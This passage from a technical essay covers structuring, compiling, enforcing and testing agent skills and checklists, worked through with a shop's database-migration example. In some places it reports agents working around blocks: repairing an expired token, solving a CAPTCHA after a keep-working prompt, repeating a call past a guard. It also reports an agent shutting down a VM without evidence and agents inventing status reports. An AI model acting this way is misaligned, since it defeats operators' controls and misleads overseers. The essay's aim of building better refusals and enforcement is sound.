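Kang and colleagues tried to cover the whole procedure with a system that turns a written policy into a chart of steps and branches. Before the agent answers each customer message, a second model identifies the first step the agent hasn't completed and gives the agent that step's requirements. GPT-5.4 succeeded in all four attempts on 19.3% of telecom support tasks unaided and 61.4% with this guidance. A guard that checked only account changes reached 20.2%. Many telecom steps involve diagnosing a fault or telling the customer what to try, so the agent can make a mistake without attempting a change that would trigger the guard.

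When Kang and colleagues put the same chart in the agent's own prompt and removed the second model, the agent completed no more permitted changes than it had with no chart in any of the three domains tested, and in retail it completed fewer. So the agent benefited from having the steps tracked externally, not from having them written down. PolicyGuide doesn't guarantee compliance, because it stops only the first unauthorised change after each customer message. If the agent immediately repeats the call, the change goes through.

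### Compiling a skill into a program

A stricter approach is to make the steps part of the program. *SIGIL* (Dantanarayana, Kashmira and colleagues, 2026) describes a compiler that does this for existing skills. A model reads the skill, lists what it requires, permits and forbids, and links each item to the source text. The model then arranges these items into a structured plan. The compiler checks the plan for gaps and inconsistencies, then translates it into code using fixed rules.

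One of their examples is a skill for handling American health records. An agent may send protected patient information to an outside company only if the two organisations have a particular agreement. The compiled program uses the model to decide whether a text contains protected information, because that takes judgement. The program itself controls the check for the agreement, and it cannot reach the sending step unless the agreement is valid.

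Dantanarayana and colleagues tested 11 public skills for work such as privacy compliance, security audits and clinical reports. Agents attempted three tasks per skill, three times each, with either the original text or a program compiled by Claude Opus 5. Adherence is the share of applicable requirements the agent met, including their order.

| | Written skill | Compiled skill |
|---|---|---|
| Adherence, range across four models | 26.2% to 54.0% | 100% for all four |
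| Adherence with programs compiled by two other models | – | 96.4% to 100% |

The four models ranged from Claude Opus 5 down to the small Llama 3.1 8B. Rewriting the skills' text helped much less than compiling them. An automatic method that revised the skills over 45 trials raised GPT-4o's adherence from 32.6% to 37.2%. Compiled skills also used 21% to 45% fewer tokens with three of the models, not counting the tokens used for compilation. Llama used about twice as many, because without compilation it had stopped before finishing the procedure.

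GPT-5 judged adherence against lists of requirements that experts had reviewed, using both the program's code and the record of the run as evidence. The 100% is therefore a model's assessment and doesn't prove full adherence. The gap also differs between versions of the study. According to Huxiu, the first version, from July 2026, reported 56% for written skills and 86% for compiled ones.

Compilation also helped agents succeed. On SkillsBench, GLM-5.2's average share of checks passed per task rose by only 3.5 percentage points, but Claude Opus 5 gained 20.8 points, Llama 34.1 and GPT-4o 35.7. This score gives partial credit, so it isn't comparable with the pass rates that Li and colleagues reported for the same benchmark.

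A compiled procedure can still be wrong. The compiler stops if its checks still find errors after a set number of repairs, but those checks can't establish that it interpreted the skill correctly. Programs compiled by GPT-5.6 Sol left out 2.5% of the required steps. A program also takes the wrong branch if a model mistakes a patient's record for ordinary text. Adherence measures only whether the agent followed the skill, not whether the skill was right. If the shop compiled its checklist, the program would forbid the edit that repairs the interrupted migration, and the agent couldn't depart from it. Dantanarayana and colleagues didn't test skills with mistakes in them, so nobody knows how often compiling a flawed skill would prevent the agent from completing its task.

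*Formal Skill* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) has people write skills as programs from the start. In its code-repair skill, the agent normally reproduces the fault, patches it, verifies the fix and reports. At each stage, the harness offers only the tools for that stage. The agent can't finish until the fix has passed verification and the required files exist.

Zhang, Gao and colleagues tested their harness, FairyClaw, on 75 tasks from Harness-Bench. With GPT-5.4 it scored 0.746, just ahead of Moltis at 0.744 and Hermes at 0.740. It used 46,800 tokens per task, while the other five harnesses used 80,400 to 108,900. With Gemini 3.1 Pro it came fourth of six but again used the fewest tokens. The token saving is clearer than any gain in quality, but the experiment compared whole harnesses, so it can't show how much of the saving came from the skills. Zhang, Gao and colleagues call the benchmark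 independent, but three of them created it with Yao and others.

These skills are harder to write, because the author must supply data formats, Python code and rules for moving between stages. Each rule can also restrict the agent too much. The code-repair skill rejects any patch that only adds lines to the end of an existing file, so an agent that could fix a bug by adding one function there would have to fix it another way.

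### What written rules can do

A gate cannot enforce goals that conflict. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave agents the job of building a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treatment costs $4,000 and discharge $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Meeting the first target means catching at least 27 of them, which costs at least $1,445 per patient on average, so no program could pass a gate that required both targets.

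A single agent usually favoured safety more than a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. Agents in teams tested the whole program less often and were less likely to fix the problems they found.

The most effective remedies were written instructions. In one version, the manager wrote a safety specification and shared it with everyone. In another, the manager made one programmer the safety lead, responsible for the whole system's safety and allowed to change any file. Across the five Claude models tested, the specification raised the share of cases caught by about 15 percentage points over the ordinary team, the safety lead by 26, and both together by 32. The specification seems to have made agents more cautious in their own parts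 of the program, but it didn't lead them to test more.

Used alone, the specification helped some models more than others, and on a second task, a news recommender, neither remedy was reliable without the other. In some versions, a reviewer had to approve each programmer's work before the programmer could finish, but this didn't reliably close the gap either. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, and their safer programs cost more per patient. Still, their results show that text can specify which goal matters more and who is responsible for the parts that nobody was assigned, which a gate can't do.

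### What to tell a blocked agent

Agents are good at getting around obstacles, and they can mistake a refusal for another one. Microsoft's agent treated an expired token as a technical fault and repaired it. According to Joshi, a bare "denied" encourages agents to retry or look for workarounds. A refusal message should instead state that the action did not happen and whether a person, a rule or a safety check blocked it. If the limit is firm, the message should also tell the agent not to look for another way.

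If the agent can remove the block itself, the message should explain how. *PolicyGuard* (2026), an earlier system from Kang and colleagues, gives the agent the missing condition or the next question to ask the customer. If only a person can remove the block, the agent should report what it was trying to do, what it has finished and who needs to act, and then stop.

The harness has to accept that report as a valid way to end the task. A reminder to keep working, like the one that led GPT-6 Astra to solve a CAPTCHA, pushes a blocked agent towards a workaround. Joshi also suggests ending the agent's turn after several refusals, but does not specify how many. Nobody has established how often models retry a refused action in another form, so the message can supplement enforcement but not replace it.

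### The shop's two enforced limits

Two lines in the shop's checklist begin with "never", and software can enforce both. Step 10 forbids running migrations on the production database. The shop can enforce this by giving the agent a production login that can read the database's structure and table sizes but can't change anything or read customers' records. Only the engineer on call has a login that can run a migration. Urgent changes then have to wait for the engineer, a delay the shop accepted when it wrote the rule.

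PostgreSQL's own refusal would be little more than "permission denied", so the shop should have its migration command return something more useful:

> Shop policy allows only the engineer on call to change production, so nothing ran. Do not try to make the change another way. Report that the migration is ready for the engineer, then stop.

The second sentence of step 3 forbids editing existing migrations. A hook that blocked every such edit would have made yesterday's interrupted migration impossible to repair. The rule matters only for databases that have already finished the migration, so the hook should refuse an edit only if the staging or production records list that migration as done. This check would have allowed the repair, because the migration never finished on staging.

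A hook on the editing tools would still miss a change made through the shell. The shop can run the same script again when the agent submits its work, because every change has to pass through that step. In both places, the shop should tell the agent which database has finished the migration, that the edit was rejected, and that the change belongs in a new file. The agent can then act on the message without stopping for help.

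## Rewriting existing skills and checklists for a stronger model

Software now enforces the shop's two bans, but the agent still loads the ten-step checklist that contained them. The engineer can revise it for the newer model in six stages:

1. Collect every instruction the agent receives, including notes it has saved for itself.
2. Label each one as a goal, fact, step, limit or check.
3. Delete the steps and checks that the model carries out unprompted.
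4. Turn the remaining steps into outcomes, with a reason for each.
5. Move limits that must never fail into software.
6. Put detail that few tasks need into files that load on demand.

These stages combine advice from Anthropic, OpenAI and developers who have revised their own files. Neither company has published data that outsiders could use to check its advice. Both can test their models far more thoroughly than customers can, so their advice is worth trying, but it is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison.

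### What Anthropic changed in Claude Code

In the best-known revision of this kind, Anthropic cut Claude Code's system prompt by more than 80% for Opus 5 and Fable 5. It describes six changes in practice that go with the cut.

| Earlier practice | Current practice | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Give the model rules | Let it use judgement | The rule on code comments (below) |
| Show examples of tool calls | Design better parameters | A to-do tool accepts only `pending`, `in_progress` or `completed` as a status |
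| Put everything in the system prompt | Load detail when a task needs it | Instructions for code review and verification became separate skills |
| Repeat instructions | Give each one once | Guidance on a tool appears only in that tool's description |
| Have users save notes to `CLAUDE.md` | Let the agent save its own memories | Users no longer need a hotkey to store a note |
| Write plans and specifications as simple text files | Supply richer references | A test suite, a web-page mock-up, or a function to port from another codebase |

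The old comment rule ("default to writing no comments") set one amount of commenting for every file. Under the new one, Claude has to match the surrounding code's "comment density, naming, and idiom". An agent can do this by looking at the file it is editing, so it writes long comments in a module that already has them and none in a module that doesn't. The new rule only works well if the surrounding code is worth imitating.

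Automatic memory makes the first stage of a revision harder, because some of the agent's instructions are now notes that no person wrote. *Audit your Agent files* (Osmani, 2026) describes running Claude Code's `/doctor` command every few weeks and reviewing the agent's memory separately.

### Deciding what to delete

The engineer labels the instructions before deleting any of them because one line can contain several kinds. Deleting all of step 3 because the model knows how to create a file would also remove the folder's location and the ban on editing old migrations.

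Steps that corrected an older model's habits are the easiest to remove. In *Rethinking skills and prompts for GPT-6 Astra*, Provencher, who works at OpenAI, gives the example of lines that encourage an agent to run tests. Earlier OpenAI models needed these lines, but GPT-6 Astra tests its work unprompted, so they can now cause unnecessary testing. Provencher also considers it excessive to require an agent to read a stack of documents before every edit, since the edit may only fix a typo.

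An instruction written to correct an older model's habit can also push a newer model too far the other way. OpenAI's November 2026 guide, *Using GPT-6.2*, recommends revisiting lines such as "be concise" because GPT-6.2 Astra already writes more concisely than earlier models.

An unsuitable line left in a skill or checklist may do more harm with a newer model. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, GPT-6 Astra follows instructions better than its predecessors but can also be more sensitive to the contents of skills and `AGENTS.md` files. Unclear or conflicting guidance in a skill may make it stop work early. In the break-even calculation, this would keep h, the harm an instruction does where it doesn't fit, from shrinking as models improve. OpenAI "strongly" recommends auditing these files. It also suggests instructing the agent to name the file and quote the line whenever a skill makes it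 pause or depart from the user's request. This relies on the model's own explanation of its behaviour, and it can't reveal a line that makes the work worse without causing a pause or departure.

Some developers skip the line-by-line review. In *Vibing Drupal*, Rockowitz describes switching to GPT-5.6, deleting `AGENTS.md` and the whole skills folder, and starting again. Osmani has read official guidance to delete context files, skills and hooks every couple of months and rebuild only what matters. Starting from scratch shows quickly what the model does by default, but it is a poor way to handle limits because the developer won't learn that a limit mattered until something goes wrong. If the shop deleted its hook on old migrations, the agent might work for months before editing one.

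The shop may also need to restore a line it has deleted. *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt* (Breunig, 2026) compares the prompts Anthropic uses in its Claude chat product. Anthropic often trains a new model to do what an old instruction required and then drops the instruction, but some habits return in later models. One is overusing the word "honestly", which the Fable 5.1 prompt discourages. The shop should keep the old checklist under version control and record why the engineer removed each line.

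A rule can be unnecessary as a default and still help a team that has seen the problem it addresses. Product Compass found rules against adding abstractions and error handling in Claude Code's prompt for smaller models, but Claude Code runs Fable 5 without them. Anthropic's guide to Fable 5 still offers developers nearly the same rules, to use if the model tidies code that nobody asked it to touch.

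Not every new model requires a revision. *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* says that prompts written for Fable 5 should work unchanged on the newer version. For Fable 5.2, however, Anthropic refers anyone reusing a system prompt, skills or harness from Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5 to guidance on reviewing them.

Anthropic also recommends making such changes only in new conversations. If a harness alters the system prompt or tools partway through a conversation with Fable 5.2, the API can reject the next request. OpenAI's API accepts edits to earlier messages with GPT-6.2 but discards the model's previous reasoning, which can lower the quality of its answers. (A harness like Freehand, in which the model edits its own history, would probably run into this too.)

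### From steps to outcomes

A step that remains after the deletions usually exists because someone wanted a particular result. Breunig gives an example of replacing the step with the result. Claude's chat prompt for Fable 5 set a number of tool calls for each kind of question, with one for a single fact, three to five for a medium task, and five to ten for deeper research. The Fable 5.1 prompt replaced these numbers with an instruction to make as many calls as a good answer needs and no more. The old numbers were guesses about how hard each kind of question would be, and the model can estimate that better after seeing the first search results.

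The old prompt discouraged bullet points without explaining why. In the same revision, Anthropic added the reason that formatting can make a friendly or emotional conversation feel too formal. Knowing this lets the model judge cases the rule doesn't mention.

But Anthropic made another rule longer, the one against storing users' financial details in Claude's memory. The new prompt specifies that a salary counts as a financial detail and a monthly rent payment doesn't. A model can't work out where Anthropic wants to draw that line through intelligence alone. Revising for a stronger model can therefore shorten the instructions about method and lengthen the ones about policy.

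Anthropic's guide to Fable 5 follows the same division. It warns that overly prescriptive skills can lower output quality, but it still recommends explicit boundaries. Fable 5 sometimes does things nobody requested, such as drafting an email or creating a backup branch in a code repository. Anthropic suggests telling it to give an assessment, not a fix, when a user is only describing a problem. Anthropic also suggests that before running any command that changes a system's state, the agent should check that the evidence supports that specific action, since a familiar symptom may have a different cause. Microsoft's cloud agent acted without sufficient evidence when it shut down a virtual machine.

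Anthropic says that rules about when to stop also work better as a principle than as a list. Its suggested text has Fable 5 pause only for a destructive or irreversible action, a real change in the scope of the work, or information that only the user has. For GPT-6.2, OpenAI similarly advises specifying the outcome and which decisions need the user. For GPT-6, it also recommends that the agent do all the work it already has permission for before asking, so that the user approves a finished result rather than a proposal. However, this wastes work if the agent has misunderstood the request.

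Both companies want the agent to check its work, but their advice addresses different failures. OpenAI offers text to stop GPT-6 Astra from repeating tests after small changes. Anthropic recommends having Fable 5 check every claim in a progress report against a tool result. It says this "nearly eliminated" invented status reports in its tests, but gives no figures. Anthropic also says that on long tasks, separate agents with a fresh context tend to check work better than the agent that did it.

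This seems to contradict the evidence from openJiuwen, where reminding Kimi K3 to check every requirement did not decide the outcome of any matched run. But both the models and the instructions were different. A reminder to double-check lets the agent decide what counts as checking, while Anthropic's version requires specific evidence for each claim.

A designer shouldn't copy all the suggested text. The Fable 5 guide alone contains 14 passages to paste into a prompt, and together they would replace much of what the designer had just deleted. Some could also conflict with an organisation's own policy. For example, one of OpenAI's passages for GPT-6 forbids the agent from introducing approval procedures for hypothetical risks, and a bank might not want that restriction. Anthropic organises its Fable 5.2 guide by symptom, so that developers start with the section on a problem they have observed.

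The revision should cover what the harness shows the model as well as its written instructions. In very long sessions, Fable 5 may offer to stop or cut its work short, most often when the harness shows it a countdown of remaining tokens. Anthropic recommends hiding such counts where possible. Freehand's meter gives the model similar information after every turn, but the Freehand results come from Opus 5.5, so they don't show whether the meter would have the same effect on Fable 5.

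### Loading detail on demand

Some instructions are useful but apply to few tasks. Provencher recommends that a skill with several workflows have a very short main file that points to separate documents, so that an agent reads only the one it needs. Claude Code does something similar with some of its tools. The agent at first sees only their names, and searches for their full definitions when it needs to use them.

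The skill's description then matters more, because it is all the agent sees when deciding whether to open the skill. Provencher advises keeping it as short as possible while still making clear when the skill applies. Codex shortens descriptions when a project has too many skills, so an agent may not see the end of a long one. Provencher's example of a bad description could make an agent open a migration skill whenever it touches anything related to a database. The shop's description, "for any change to the order database", is also too broad. A better one would be "Use when adding, removing or altering tables or columns in the order database."

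An agent can also fail to open a skill it needs, as Claude often did in the experiment by Liu and colleagues, so anything that matters in most tasks should stay in the context file. Anthropic recommends using that file mainly for what an agent wouldn't expect in a codebase, such as a rule that all type definitions go in one large file, and leaving out what the agent can see by looking at the code.

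### The shop's checklist, line by line

The engineer now applies this to the ten steps. The new skill opens with the goal, which was missing from the checklist: "Store the new information correctly for every order, without losing existing data or closing the shop." The rest replaces the old steps one by one.

| Old step | New text | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the whole of `schema.sql` before doing anything else. | `schema.sql` shows only migrations that have finished. Staging may also contain changes from an interrupted one. | The model reads the file unprompted but can't tell that it is incomplete. |
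| 2. Write a numbered plan and wait for a person to approve it. | Ask before you start only if it is unclear what data to keep, or if the change would delete data. | The engineer on call reviews the finished migration anyway. |
| 3. Create one new file in `db/migrations`. Never edit an existing migration. | Migrations are in `db/migrations`. A database that has finished a migration never runs it again. | A hook enforces the ban, and the fact explains when an edit is useless. |
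| 4. Add every new column as nullable, with no default value. | The migration must not lock the production orders table for more than two seconds, because customers can't check out during a lock. | The old step was one way to avoid a long lock on an old version of PostgreSQL. |
| 5. Write a rollback script that reverses the change exactly. | The engineer must be able to undo the change without losing orders placed since. | An exact reversal could delete new data. |
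| 6. Run the migration on the local test database. | The local test database is disposable and can't reach production. Use it without asking. | The model tests unprompted but may ask for permission it doesn't need. |
| 7. Run the full test suite. If a test fails, fix the cause and return to step 6. | Tests of the affected code must pass. Report failures that the change didn't cause, but don't fix them. | The harness runs the full suite when the agent submits its work. |
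| 8. Back up the staging database, then run the migration there. | Back up staging before you run the migration there, because it holds test orders that nobody can recreate. | The order matters, so the step stays and gains a reason. |
| 9. Start the application on staging and confirm that the orders page loads. | Finish only when no order on staging lacks a value it should have, and no existing data has changed by accident. `check_migration` reports both. | The page can load when the new data is missing. |
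| 10. Never run a migration on the production database. Hand it to the engineer on call. | Give the engineer on call the migration, the results of the checks and anything you couldn't verify. | The agent's login can't change production, so the text only has to cover the handover. |

The new version is longer because facts and reasons take more words than commands. It still leaves the agent more freedom, since only the line about the backup prescribes an order of work. The permission in line 6 follows an example from Provencher, in which a developer tells GPT-6 Astra that the local tests can't access production and that it may run them, fix failures and rerun them without asking each time.

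Line 4 involves a tradeoff. Newer versions of PostgreSQL can add a column with a fixed default value without rewriting the table, so the old ban is often unnecessary. But without it, the agent has to know which changes cause a long lock and check the size of the table. The older model may not manage that, which is a good reason to keep the original step in the separate file that only that model loads. The engineer also has to resolve a conflict with the shop's context file, which requires every column to have a value. If an optional gift message may be empty, that rule needs an exception.

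The new text gives the agent a much better chance of handling yesterday's half-applied migration. The agent learns at the start that staging may contain changes that `schema.sql` doesn't show. The hook lets it repair yesterday's file. If it tries to finish while two-thirds of the orders lack a delivery date, it fails the condition in line 9.

This test favors the new text, because the engineer already knew about the interrupted migration when writing it. A fairer test would use a problem the engineer hadn't considered, such as another agent changing staging at the same moment. The new text doesn't mention that either, but the condition in line 9 would catch some of the damage, because it describes the data the shop wants and applies whatever caused the error.

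### Whether a model can infer what an organisation wants

The rewritten checklist still contains a lot of information, and some developers expect even this to become unnecessary. In *The Bitter Lesson Ate Your AI Factory*, Zmiev (2026) argues that each new model makes the workflows built around its predecessor useless. The "factories" are systems that push work through fixed stages and agents with fixed jobs. According to Zmiev, separate planning modes became unnecessary once GPT-5.4 could keep track of a long list of tasks. Later, Opus 5.5 made good decisions cheaply enough that people stopped having a cheap model do the work and consult Fable 5. Zmiev adds that people often keep using a workflow for months after it stops helping.

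As evidence, Zmiev cites an experiment by Dan Luu, who gave agents 26 testing instructions and some popular testing skills while they implemented Zstd, a data-compression format. Agents with no extra instructions did well above average, and agents given the popular skills did worse.

One objection is that someone has to tell a model what an organisation wants. The Zstd experiment doesn't refute this, because a compression format has a published specification and the agent can test whether a file is unchanged after being compressed and decompressed. Chess, another of Zmiev's examples, similarly has rules that define winning. But what the shop wants isn't in any public specification, and no model could deduce from the code that staging holds test orders nobody can recreate, or how long a lock the shop will tolerate.

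Davis (2026), in *The Humanoid Lesson*, reaches a similar conclusion despite sharing Zmiev's view of harnesses. Davis doubts that much of the software that supports AI models will survive as models improve, but thinks the problems people have always had with information will remain, because models and people find it about equally hard to access knowledge that an organisation never wrote down. For example, neither a model nor a brilliant new employee would know at first who has to approve a database change.

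According to Anthropic's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5* (2026), an agent will follow instructions that are too specific even when it should change course. If the instructions are too vague, it falls back on common industry practice, which may not suit the organisation.

*Astra for Coding* (Ronacher, 2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-6 Astra was free to choose its whole workflow, manage its own context and start other agents. The goal was a version of Python that added virtual threads and lexical scoping. After 35 hours and about 4 billion tokens, the project had "delivered absolutely nothing of value". The experiment shows that freedom over method isn't enough for success. But it was a single weekend's work on an ambitious goal, and Ronacher didn't run the same project with a prescribed workflow, so it doesn't show whether steps, a more precise goal or regular reviews would have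 helped.

Zmiev still sees value in getting requirements from the user, which is one part of writing detailed specifications. Zmiev also accepts that many skills and guardrails remain relevant, so the disagreement with the objection is narrower than the title suggests. As with Sutton's original lesson, the argument is about method. An organisation still has to write down its goals, facts and limits, but that is no reason to write down the steps, which may not show what the organisation wants.

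But people often can't describe what they want in advance, and an old step may be the only record of it. Anthropic's field guide has a category for things so obvious to someone that they would never write them down. The engineer who wrote "back up the staging database" knew its contents were valuable and saw no need to explain. A colleague who deletes the step because the model knows how to make backups would also delete the only hint that this database needs one.

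The shop should therefore find out why a step exists before deleting it. The field guide recommends having the model interview the user one question at a time, starting with the questions whose answers would most change the design. The shop's agent could read the checklist and interview the engineer in the same way, asking what went wrong before step 4 was added and who would notice if step 8 were removed. If the engineer has left and nobody else knows why a step exists, keeping it for now is safer than guessing.

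### Where steps should stay

For GPT-5.5, OpenAI advised removing detailed process guidance and letting the model choose its path "unless the product requires that path". The clearest exceptions are legal requirements, such as the notice a bank must give by phone. In these cases, the steps are part of what the organisation wants, so there is no better method for the model to find. Anthropic similarly advises against over-constraining skills "except in highly important areas".

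A step should also stay if doing it out of order would be hard to undo, as with the shop's backup. The shop could remove even this step by having the command that runs migrations on staging make the backup first.

Files are harder to rewrite when several models share them. Provencher points out that the skills in a code repository also guide other contributors' agents, and that instructions that help OpenAI's smaller Sol or Luna models may over-constrain GPT-6 Astra. Zmiev likewise exempts small models from the argument against workflows, meaning those with around 27 billion parameters that people run on their own computers.

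Steps may also be worth keeping for work the agent can do but does unreliably, since skills seemed to help older models mostly by making them more consistent. If the shop's agent handles the same kind of migration well one day and badly another, a short ordered list is easy to try before a longer explanation.

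## Testing whether an instruction should stay

The engineer has decided which of the ten steps to delete, keep or rewrite, but many of those decisions rest on guesses about what the newer model does without being told. In a removal test, the engineer checks such a guess by running the agent on the same tasks with and without the instruction and comparing the results.

Anthropic used removal tests in April 2026, after users complained that Claude Code had got worse. To make Claude Opus 4.7 less wordy, it had recently added a system prompt line that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Several weeks of internal testing had found no harm. According to *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, staff then removed lines from the prompt to see what each one did, using a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop in coding performance for both Opus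 4.6 and Opus 4.7, which the original tests had been too narrow to show. Anthropic withdrew the line four days after shipping it.

### Running the same tasks with and without it

To test an instruction, the engineer needs two versions of the harness that differ only in that instruction. The agent should attempt every task several times with each version, starting from the same files, because one attempt is not enough to compare them. In a comparison on five coding tasks in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026), one configuration led by 0.054 in average score, entirely because of a single task. After three runs per configuration, the lead shrank to 0.0035 and the difference on that task disappeared. Jarmak treats three runs as a workable minimum.

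Everything except the instruction has to stay the same in both arms of the test, including the model version, its settings, the tools and the scoring program. Both arms should also run in the same period, because a provider can change a hosted product without the customer noticing. On 4 March 2026, for example, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium. If a team had tested Claude Code with an instruction in February and without it in late March, it would have measured the combined effect of both changes.

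Engineers should record cost and time as well as pass rate, which alone can miss what an instruction does. In a test in *LH-Bench* (2026), Claude Code's average cost was $3.75 with an expert-written skill and $6.45 without it, apparently because the agent backtracked more without it. The whole test had only seven pairs of runs, but it shows that deleting instructions can make an agent more expensive.

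The test should record how often the agent backs up staging, both with and without the shop's instruction to do so. If the agent does it just as often without the instruction, the instruction is redundant. If the agent often skips the backup even with the instruction, the shop learns little about whether backups help, and it should reword the instruction or enforce it.

Harmful actions need to be counted separately from task failures, because an agent can take one and still pass the task. *Trace-to-Architecture* (2026) describes a test in which researchers removed the checks on an agent's actions in ScienceWorld, a text simulation of science experiments. The errors that the checks were meant to stop appeared in 30 of 241 tasks, up from none. Sixteen more tasks ended in fatal failure, 12 of them at the action that the checks would have flagged.

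Testing an agent without seeing any harm is only weak evidence that it won't cause harm on rare occasions. If an agent does nothing harmful in n independent runs, the true rate of harmful runs could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. For 340 runs, that is about 0.9%, so a test with no harmful runs doesn't justify removing the software limit on production.

### Adding irrelevant text of the same length

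Deleting an instruction also shortens the context, and extra text can distract a model. A third arm separates these two effects by replacing the instruction with unrelated text of equal length. Comparing results from this arm with those from the arm without the instruction measures the effect of length, and comparing them with results from the arm with the instruction measures the effect of content.

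Yang and Fan (2026), in *Signal or Noise?*, used this design to test 31 public skills on 50 web-development projects. They put each skill in the prompt, so the agent could not choose whether to load it. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of tasks passed within two attempts.

| Model | Skill compared with nothing | Unrelated text compared with nothing | Skill compared with unrelated text |
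|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −4.2 | −3.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | −2.3 | −3.5 | +1.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −2.0 | −0.6 | −1.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | −1.3 | −0.2 | −1.1 |

Most of the loss for Claude and Qwen came from length, so a shorter skill might fix it. For DeepSeek and GPT-5.1, the content seems to have been the problem, and shortening the skill would help only if that removed the bad advice. But several of these differences are small enough to be due to chance, and stronger models may be less easily distracted.

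*SkillCenter* (Sha, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect of length. Claude Haiku 4.5 passed 87% of 1,979 programming and data tasks without skills, 83% with skills found by keyword search and 84% with irrelevant skills. But on tasks that depended on invented conventions that only one skill documented, it passed none without that skill and 72% with it. The model could already do most of the ordinary tasks, so the retrieved skills had little to add.

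The third arm helps the engineer choose between shortening a harmful instruction and correcting it. The engineer doesn't need it to decide whether to delete the instruction, because deletion removes the content and the length together. The arm is worth running when the instruction is a skill several pages long, but hardly worth it for a single line.

### Ordinary, intended and unforeseen cases

Suppose the shop wants to know whether the newer model should still get the old step 4, which requires new columns to be nullable and have no default value. Most of the test tasks should be ordinary database changes, such as adding a column to a small table, where the step will probably make little difference. The rest should recreate the problem the step was written to prevent, in which adding a column with a default value locks the orders table for too long.

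The set also needs cases that whoever wrote the step didn't foresee, where following the step literally fails. For example, the checkout code might crash if a new tax column is empty, even for a moment. The shop can take ordinary cases from its past migrations and intended cases from its incident records. It has to construct the unforeseen ones by breaking an assumption behind the instruction, as *When Successful Strategies Fail* does.

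Someone other than the instruction's author should write these tasks. *SkillsBench Review* notes that contributors to SkillsBench wrote both the tasks and the skills. In the task on investment managers' holdings, the skill's example compares the same two quarters as the task. Writing tests also settles what the agent should do. Anthropic notes in its advice on evaluations that two engineers can read the same specification and disagree about an edge case until a test forces them to choose.

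The table gives invented results for 340 tasks.

| Cases | Tasks | Passed with step 4 | Passed without step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 240 | 192 (80%) | 190 (79%) |
| Intended | 60 | 51 (85%) | 30 (50%) |
| Unforeseen | 40 | 8 (20%) | 30 (75%) |
| All | 340 | 251 (74%) | 250 (74%) |

Step 4 prevents about as many failures as it causes, so its average effect is close to zero. Because it does both, the shop shouldn't keep it as it is or simply delete it. The engineer's rewritten line about locking the orders table might keep the benefit and avoid most of the harm.

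The mix of cases in a test set rarely matches real work, so the engineer also has to weight each group's result by its share of real work. If 10% of the shop's real changes are intended cases and 2% are unforeseen ones, step 4 adds 0.10 × 35 − 0.02 × 55 = 2.4 points to the real pass rate, ignoring the tiny difference on ordinary changes.

Averages from real experiments hide similar differences. In Yang and Fan's experiment, skills lowered DeepSeek's pass rate by 7.3 points on easy tasks and raised it by 11.7 on moderate ones. They suspect that the skills kept the model from varying small choices, such as the wording of a button, on its second attempt.

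### How many tasks a test needs

The size of a test depends on the smallest difference that would change the shop's decision. By convention, researchers accept a 5% chance of reporting a difference when none exists, and want an 80% chance (the test's power) of detecting a real one. If the two arms run on separate tasks, each arm needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two pass rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution. To detect a rise from 70% to 75%, that is 7.85 × (0.21 + 0.1875) / 0.0025, or about 1,250 runs per arm. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number.

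Running both arms on the same tasks removes much of the variation caused by some tasks being harder than others. What matters then is how many tasks change their result. If a share b improves and a share c gets worse, the number of tasks needed is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [b + c − (b − c)²] / (b − c)²

If 8% of tasks improve and 3% get worse, the test needs 7.85 × (0.11 − 0.0025) / 0.0025, or about 340 tasks. Each task runs once in each arm, so the test takes about 680 runs, compared with 2,500 for the unpaired version.

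That example may be optimistic, because only 11% of its tasks change result. In the 18 comparisons by Tank and Nama, between 13% and 34% of tasks changed result when agents got skills. Detecting a net gain of 5 points would take about 620 tasks if 20% change, and about 1,060 if 34% do. A pilot on a few dozen tasks gives the engineer a rough estimate of the share that change before the full test.

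Many published tests are too small to support deleting an instruction. *Group of Skills* (2026) compared two ways of selecting skills on 87 tasks, with three runs each, and found a difference of 2.2 points (95% confidence interval −3.9 to 8.8). *When Skills Don't Help* (2026) ran an agent 180 times on hacking exercises and found an 8.9-point advantage with skills (interval −6.8 to 24.6). The skills could have caused a moderate loss or a very large gain, so the result doesn't show that they were useless. Before the shop deletes a line because it "makes no difference", the interval should rule out any loss from the deletion that the shop would mind.

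### Repeated runs of the same task

Running one migration ten times gives a good estimate of how an instruction affects that migration, but little information about how it affects others. If the instruction happens to suit that migration, all ten results are skewed in its favor.

*EconSkills* (2026) reports that a matching skill turned 46 failures into passes and 21 passes into failures, with p = 0.0031. The test treated all 300 pairs of runs as independent, but they came from only 100 tasks. If each affected task had changed in the same way in all three runs, about 15 tasks would have improved and 7 worsened, and p would be about 0.13. The correct p-value is probably between the two, since runs of the same task are neither identical nor independent.

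The variance of the average difference, which determines how precise the result is, shows what repetition can and can't do:

variance = (B + R/m) / n

Here n is the number of tasks and m is the number of runs per task in each arm. B measures how much the instruction's true effect varies between tasks, and R measures the random variation between runs. Adding runs per task reduces only R/m, while adding tasks reduces the contributions of both B and R/m.

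If B is 0.05 and R is 0.15, detecting a 5-point difference takes about 630 tasks with one run per task in each arm, or about 250 with five. Even with unlimited runs per task, the test would need about 160 tasks. The five-run version takes twice as many runs overall, so it makes sense only when tasks are scarcer than computing time. The analysis should count each task once, however many times it ran. *Mining Agent Skills from Production Traces* (2026) uses five runs per task in each arm and counts each task once.

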